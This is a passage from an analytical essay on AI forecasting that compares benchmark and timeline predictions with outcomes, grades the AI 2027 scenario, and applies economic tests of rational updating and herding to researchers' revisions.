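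| Benchmark | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 | Best score by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% | 94% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% | not given |

He was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, and his LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best models still passed both forecasts a year early. He had not expected 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

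Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is proportionally as large as one from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easier to see in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Epoch AI gives the best FrontierMath score in late 2024 as 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. By the end of 2025 the score was about 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, so the odds had doubled about five times in a year. Another nine months at that pace would take the score to about 90%, close to the actual 94%. A straight-line forecast in percentage points would have been below 70%.

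However, that calculation depends on the starting point. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Starting from 24%, the odds doubled only once during 2025, and the same method gives about 54% for September 2026. Both starting points are defensible, so a careful forecaster who followed the good advice to extend the trend could have reached either answer.

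Some people forecast much better with less information. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
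| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were slightly too low on three benchmarks, far too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a respectable record for a year with so much change. Several forecasters could already see o3's scores, which had raised the SWE-Bench Verified result from 55% to 71.7%. Even so, they had expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while in August 2025 most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

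The 421 forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, 73% had worked or studied in AI, and most of those had five years' experience or less. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, and they forecast about as well as the others, if anything slightly worse. Following the benchmarks closely was probably what mattered for accuracy.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss, but Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion. The forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about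 0.6% did.

### When will most experts agree that AGI exists?

These results don't settle when AI will be able to do everything people can do. In March 2025, a panel convened by the AAAI, whose Fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier, reported that 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many newspapers treated this as a judgment on the companies' plans.

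The 76% figure is compatible with almost any date, because it would include someone who thinks two more good ideas are needed and expects them by 2030. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. By March 2025 the leading developers were already training models by reinforcement learning, letting them reason at length before answering, and building software that let them act as agents. Todd counts these three methods and training ever larger models on text as the four sources of progress that have kept working since. Respondents who took "scaling" to mean only training larger models on text, and thought it would not be enough, were agreeing with the developers.

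The answers resemble those of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022, only 17% of whom thought scaling alone would be enough. That view was not much more common three years later, though models had become larger and better.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked more directly when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

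The panel's date is three years later than the 2023 ESPAI median, which seems strange because the panel's definition should be much easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person.

The wording of the question explains much of it. Panelists gave the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI existed, and then the year they expected this agreement if it happened. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but that economists and computer scientists will argue about it until 2042, should therefore answer 2042. The answer also depends on who is on the panel by then and how readily they change their minds.

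The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057, halfway between the dates for 50% and 75%. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate questions. This correction moves the date later, so it partly cancels the other error in quoting "AGI by 2050" as the panel's even-odds date.

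In a similar LEAP question, panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The institute has presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But if every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the others would choose "rapid", they would all think it had no chance of winning most of the votes.

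The panel's forecasts of AI's effects are easier to interpret. The forecasts are on a scale from Nate Silver, on which electricity is a level 8, or once-a-century, technology, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10. That is a combined 35% chance of reaching at least level 9, while the median expert gave about a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Some experts evidently think AI could have effects on that scale without settling the argument about AGI.

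### Comparing the groups

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

The ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the results of the 2022 tournament, but the superforecasters seem to have learned since then. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, they expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI's importance both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the superforecasters'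 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on Silver's scale and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely moved. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, and 11% of the participants lowered theirs by more than a full level.

Even the revised forecasts may have been too slow. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any model could do with 80% success took an expert about an hour and a half, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All three groups expected this to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

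Company leaders' better record is hard to interpret because they see models months before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also gain from sounding confident, so they would have been optimistic whether or not progress was fast. The AI Forecast Ledger, which grades the most publicized predictions, gives them a much worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The Ledger gives a prediction that comes true six months late the same mark as one that never does, and the most publicized predictions are not a representative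 sample. Still, Todd's six to eighteen months is a generous summary if it includes Musk's predictions.

Todd is also assessing forecasts that include his own. He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell inside his stated range and two were far too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by then, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most people, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and he finds none.

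Forecasters who follow AI for a living also moved in different directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, traced the AGI dates of well-known people and found that most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone in the group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. So AI progress in 2025 disappointed the people with the earliest dates, although the progress in mathematics astonished the LEAP panel. Both reactions were reasonable, given what each group had expected.

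### The scenario that was ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, was the best-known of the aggressive forecasts. It described how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, in enough detail that it could be proved wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months.

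The delays were uneven. The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified at 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace the team meant to predict, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging. Averaging the predictions individually, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the writers, who were grading their own predictions, prefer the lower figure that grouping gives.

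By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd, citing *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gives 70 to 90%. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He adds that the scenario showed the course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median dates, so they were not surprised when events fell somewhat behind it.

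The most important quantity in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research. The team judged it to be behind schedule in February but ahead in November. METR had estimated in the meantime that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making research 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

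So the people with nearly the earliest dates in the field had also underestimated something by a wide margin. METR's figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and a true value near the bottom of that range would put the scenario ahead of actual progress again. The team changed its forecasts anyway. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This roughly means that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Every member of the team now expects it during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, about two decades before the LEAP experts expect a majority of their panel to agree that AGI exists.

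## Testing for herding: what the record can distinguish

By late 2026 nearly every group that forecasts AI had revised its dates, and some had done so several times. Economists can test, from a record of revisions, whether people use evidence well and whether they copy one another, but most of these tests need more data than anyone has on machine learning researchers. The tests are still worth working through, because much of what looks like herding would also appear if researchers thought independently.

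### What a rational forecaster can expect of her own revisions

Suppose that in 2019 a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling suffices, meaning that ever larger models of the existing kind will reach human-level AI. A company is about to train a much larger model. She thinks this model has an 80% chance of showing striking new abilities if scaling suffices, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

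Before the training run, she should put the probability of the new abilities at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If they appear, her belief that scaling suffices rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%. If they don't, it falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is her original 20%.

The same holds for any rational forecaster and any evidence, so she expects her later probability to equal, on average, her current one. If she expected to be at 30% on average after the training run, she would already have grounds for saying 30%. One large revision is therefore compatible with good judgment, and this researcher has nearly a one in three chance of going from 20% to 50% overnight. But if she could have predicted a long run of large revisions in one direction, she must have been leaving out something she already knew.

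The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) adds in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that the expected revision has to be zero, but its direction is often predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of becoming far less so.

Another of his examples, from Katja Grace, is closer to the case of AI. A boat is heading down a river that probably (80%) has a waterfall two miles on. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile on will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. They will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and their chance of dying will then be 10%. So they can expect to become more worried, by two percentage points, about something that probably won't happen. In the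 same way, a researcher who thinks AI progress will probably continue, but might stall, should expect to move her forecast date a little earlier in each year without a stall.

Carlsmith also says that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will grow to x times its current value. For example, if they thought the chance of doubling was above one half, their average expected future probability would exceed their present one, even if it fell to zero in every other case.

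The limit hardly constrains the surveys. The combined probability of HLMI arriving by 2047 rose from about 33% in the 2022 survey to 50% in the 2023 survey, a factor of one and a half. A rational forecaster in 2022 could have given herself up to a two in three chance of making exactly that revision.

The limit is much stricter for confident dismissals. Carlsmith's example is David Thorstad, a philosopher who once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone who believes that should be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will never exist cannot rationally come to doubt this. The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows was anonymous, so nobody can check whether any who answered "never" have since changed their minds, but if any have, their answer, taken literally, was too confident.

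Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would build the dangerous kind of system by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would put the danger at only about 8% if he were faced with such a system. He realized he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He thinks he had accepted the argument in the abstract without picturing what it described. He had been working among people who took AI risk seriously, so a norm of dismissing it is a poor explanation for his low figure.

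He also warns against applying the rule too strictly. A person asked for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. That is a ten-billion-fold change with no new evidence, but it doesn't show that the person failed to follow the news, because they had no worked-out probability to begin with. Many ESPAI respondents had no settled view either, so forecasts that break the rule may only mean that they made up numbers on the spot.

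### How much a thirteen-year shift amounts to

The rule applies to probabilities, but the surveys' best-known result is a median year, which can have a predictable direction of change even when the forecaster updates correctly. Suppose the researcher expects HLMI in 2035 if scaling suffices and in 2060 if it doesn't, and that she starts with a 21% probability that it suffices, instead of 20%. Her median is 2060. If the new abilities appear (about a one in three chance), that probability rises to 51.5% and her median moves 25 years earlier, to 2035. If they don't appear, her median stays at 2060. Her median can therefore only move earlier, even though her probabilities obey the rule exactly.

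A fair test therefore has to follow the chance of HLMI by some fixed year. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide one that needs no view about what the evidence was or how strong it was. They measure how far a belief moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the person is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The researcher who started at 20% meets this condition:

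| | Chance | Belief | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | | 20% | | 0.160 |
| New abilities appear | 32% | 50% | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| No new abilities | 68% | 6% | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Average afterwards | | 20% | 0.042 | 0.118 |

On average her uncertainty falls from 0.160 to 0.118, a drop of 0.042, which equals her average movement. People who keep changing their minds should be getting closer to an answer, but someone who swings from 20% to 30% and back is no closer to one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of making ten such round trips.

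The next table shows the same measures for the chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2016 and 2022 figures are linear interpolations between the published 10% and 50% dates.

| Survey | Chance of HLMI by 2047 | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34% | | 0.226 |
| 2022 | 33% | 0.0001 | 0.222 |
| 2023 | 50% | 0.028 | 0.250 |

The thirteen-year shift raised the probability of human-level AI by 2047 by 17 percentage points. The rise could be as little as 10 points, because the true 2022 curve probably rises faster at first than a straight line and may have reached 40% by 2047. Respondents also became less certain about 2047. That alone isn't a fault, since the researcher in the example also becomes less certain if the new abilities appear. Only a pattern over many revisions would be suspicious, and Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the total movement is at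 least 3. Reaching that would take more than a hundred revisions as large as the one in 2023.

The choice of year also matters, because the test cannot detect any error in a revision that starts from 50%. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are then equal whatever the new forecast is. Applied to the 2022 forecast for 2060, the median year, the test would therefore find perfect rationality however the forecast was revised.

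The test also cannot show that the forecasts moved too little between 2016 and 2022, because a small total movement can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning slightly, so an observer's belief that he will win can climb from 50% to 100% while the squared changes add up to almost nothing.

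Another problem is that these figures average over different people. If half the respondents had moved sharply earlier and half sharply later, the average would not have changed. The test works best on individuals, and Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, those forecasters moved 20% more than they should have, so practised forecasters can change their minds too much. There is no comparable figure for machine learning researchers.

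### Whether researchers under-reacted

If researchers under-reacted, their successive revisions should tend to go in the same direction. The usual test is whether each revision correlates with the one before. Augenblick and Rabin find that their test is better at detecting several common biases, but that a correlation test probably works better for errors that people correct in the next period. Researchers who ignored GPT-3 and then caught up after seeing ChatGPT would have made that kind of error.

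The 2016 forecast gave a 34% chance of HLMI by 2047. That should have dropped to about 30% by 2022 simply because HLMI had not yet arrived, but the 2022 forecast was 33%. News between 2016 and 2022 therefore added three or four points, and news over the following year added 17. Two upward revisions in a row are consistent with under-reaction, a pattern the raw figures hide because they show a one-point fall before the 17-point rise. The title of the AI Impacts paper on the 2024 survey, which includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", suggests another upward revision.

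Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of herding, because three independent revisions, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting even a strong correlation of 0.5 between successive revisions takes about thirty pairs, and four surveys provide only two.

The changing samples also make herding harder to test for. Suppose the 2022 respondents happened to be a little more sceptical than the field. Then the change from 2016 to 2022 would look too small and the change from 2022 to 2023 too large. Errors like this push successive revisions in opposite directions, so they can hide real under-reaction or exaggerate a jump. Surveying the same people each time would avoid the problem, but the only researchers who answered twice were the 49 in the 2019 survey, and their forecasts moved later if they changed at all.

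Even a real run of revisions in one direction would not settle whether forecasters were herding. Another of Carlsmith's commenters notes that interest rate forecasts in financial markets have seemed to shift predictably for years, and that this can be rational when rates contain a slow-moving trend. People who reasonably doubt that a trend will last will be surprised repeatedly in the same direction if it does. The no-predictable-revision rule concerns the average over all the ways things might have gone, so a run of revisions in the one history of AI we have observed does not necessarily violate it.

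The evidence for an early date is also easy to overstate, because a researcher who had read the scaling results closely at the time could have taken them as a reason for a late one. A third commenter recalls an argument that several people made between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which nobody would pay, so progress would soon stall unless human-level AI came first. The arithmetic is right: GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, and five years of such doubling multiplies that about 200,000 times. The argument failed because computation was actually doubling every six to ten months, and because models gained more from it than the first scaling laws implied.

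If researchers did under-react, they may have done so without following anyone. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If GPT-3 was strong evidence, this habit alone could have kept the 2022 median where it was. The same habit would lead people to make too much of a single impressive conversation with a chatbot.

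### Testing whether forecasters lean toward the consensus

Research on stock analysts offers a more direct test of herding. In *Who Herds?* (2006), the economists Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings with the consensus at the time and with actual earnings.

Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and one analyst privately thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, earnings will fall below her forecast half the time. If she publishes $1.05 to avoid standing out, they will fall below it less often, perhaps 31% of the time if her typical error is ten cents. Bernhardt and his colleagues therefore counted how often forecasts above the consensus proved too high and how often those below it proved too low. The average of the two shares is 50% for honest forecasters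 and lower for those who herd. It was above 50% for the analysts they studied, which means the analysts had exaggerated their differences from the consensus, presumably to be noticed.

Because the test averages the two shares, it does not count a mistake common to everyone as herding. Suppose that every researcher dated a mathematical milestone too late. Everyone with a date later than the consensus went too far in their own direction, and no one with an earlier date did, so the average is exactly 50%. The field's failure to foresee AI's progress in mathematics is therefore no evidence of herding by this standard, however large the failure was. The test also misses people who simply repeat the consensus, because it counts only forecasts that differ from it.

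Running the test on researchers would require knowing, for each forecast, what the person predicted, what they thought the consensus was, and what happened. HLMI has not arrived, so the test would have to use many milestones and test scores on different subjects. AI Impacts has published the 2023 responses, but without names, so nobody can follow a respondent from one survey to the next. The survey also asked people how far they thought they disagreed with the typical researcher, but not what date they thought that researcher would give. Asking for both their own date and the typical researcher's, as the NLP survey did with opinions, would take respondents perhaps a minute.

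The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is better suited to testing for herding, since the institute questions the same people repeatedly and many of the questions have answers within a year or two. An analyst would have to leave out the questions that ask what share of the panel will hold some opinion, because copying the panel is the right way to answer those. The institute at first reported some of these answers as ordinary probabilities, but a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, notes that the institute has since corrected the wording.

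### Signs of herding in the record

Without such data, one can still check the record for signs of herding. People who copy one another should make similar forecasts, but the 2023 respondents' forecasts were very far apart. The uncertainty band around the combined forecast was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to convergence among respondents. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risk, which counts against strong herding even within small groups.

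Wide disagreement does not rule out a milder pull toward the middle, because random answers add scatter that could hide it. One check would be to compare the spread of junior and senior researchers' dates. Junior researchers have more to lose by sounding odd, so if career concerns caused herding, their dates should cluster closer to the median. The published comparison covers only typical dates, which did not differ significantly by years in the field or citations.

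That result also fits poorly with the norm explanation. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, and so had missed the years when public dismissal was strongest. If a norm had shaped what researchers believed, those who had worked under it longest should have been slowest to change their minds and should have given later dates. They might all have changed their minds together when ChatGPT appeared, but people would not usually drop a belief absorbed over a whole career so uniformly.

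Herding also predicts a gap between what people think and what they say, and the evidence for this is better. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of public posts. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while Coxon hears the same people express fear. This is one person's account, and it concerns danger, not dates. But it fits with Hinton's remark that people who work for organisations censor themselves, and with the old contrast between public dismissal and anonymous polls. However, the late median forecasts came from anonymous surveys, so self-censorship in public may not explain them.

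If opinion within the field was slowing researchers' forecasts, insiders should have been slower than outsiders to move to earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament, however, the AI experts gave earlier dates than the superforecasters. By 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' dates were earlier than the experts', while the public's were still much later than both. Forecasts on the Metaculus website moved further than the researchers' did. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait there fell from 50 years to five, even under definitions of AGI that include robotics. But the Metaculus forecasters had also started with a wait of about 50 years, so late dates were not limited to people inside the field.

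It is also unclear who counts as an insider. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Researchers from the leading companies took the prospect of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers had seen the newest models and had a stake in their importance, while the academics had seen less and had colleagues who distrusted the companies. The difference could come from information, self-interest or local norms, and 25 interviews can't separate these explanations.

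The most telling prediction of herding is that researchers should revise their views more in response to what has become acceptable to say than in response to new results. The steady answers about danger in 2023 count against this, and so do the answers about an intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. ESPAI asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly right.

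Researchers were willing to take the idea seriously in an anonymous questionnaire before it was acceptable in public, and their answers about it did not change after it became acceptable. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did move earlier, but so did their dates for tasks that the new models were good at, which suggests that they were responding to results rather than herding.

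Permission seems to have mattered more for what people said publicly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported two days after Coxon's resignation that other prominent figures had backed the warning. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Zeteo listed nine experts and said people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were speaking up in response. A resignation is not a technical result, and so many people are unlikely to have formed a new opinion in the same two days. They probably already held it, and Coxon's posts, one of which drew 24 million views, made it easier to say. Pluralistic ignorance would end in roughly this way, but journalists seeking quotations on the day's biggest story would also produce a cluster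 of statements.

Carlsmith's rule can be used to judge researchers who wait for permission in what they believe as well as in what they say. He writes that some people intend to keep their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% until experts start to worry. Deferring to experts is reasonable, but today's estimate should then reflect the chance that experts will worry later. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of that, and it would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate today should be at least 0.1%. Carlsmith suspects from experience, but has not measured, that the main barriers to changing one's mind quickly enough are embarrassment, group loyalty and status.

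### Herding toward early dates

Each of these mechanisms could also work in the other direction. Hinton's reversal influenced Bengio's, and both reversals were well known before the 2023 survey. Few of that survey's respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so many might have relied on whatever they had heard most recently. If they relied on it too heavily, part of the thirteen-year shift is herding toward a new consensus. The forecast dates for truck driving and laundry stayed steady, which is evidence against general excitement but does not rule out a smaller effect.

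People concerned about AI risk may also feel pressure to conform. In a group that worries human-level AI is close, someone who says 2060 may feel as awkward as someone who said 2030 at a machine learning conference in 2015. Members also talk to one another a great deal, as Kokotajlo did with Greenblatt before changing his date. But they can agree without any copying, since people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to join. An outsider who finds that the members agree on 2030 cannot tell from that whether they persuaded one another or already agreed when they joined. Either way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

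Sarma and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI forecasting as a whole, because it relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. They recommend bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and others who might challenge its shared assumptions. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence matters particularly for early dates, because some of the earliest come from the heads of AI companies.

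Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI, once heard another worrier say he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Anyone who followed that policy would respond to every alarming result and no reassuring one, and could predict becoming steadily more worried, which violates the rule. Carlsmith also applies the limit on revisions to people who expect catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure of it should think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

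Forecasters with early dates do not seem to have simply copied one another in one direction. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when progress disappointed them, and earlier again in 2026. They could have been responding to news, or following one another in both directions. Forecasters also disagree with one another. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. Both follow the benchmarks closely, but better scores may not lead to large effects on the wider world.

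Scored forecasts are one way to check whether the early dates come from better judgment. In AI Digest's survey, the people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the results of 2025 about as accurately as the other respondents. Their forecasts should have been more accurate if the early dates came from a better understanding of AI, and less accurate if they came from excitement alone, so this result favors neither explanation.
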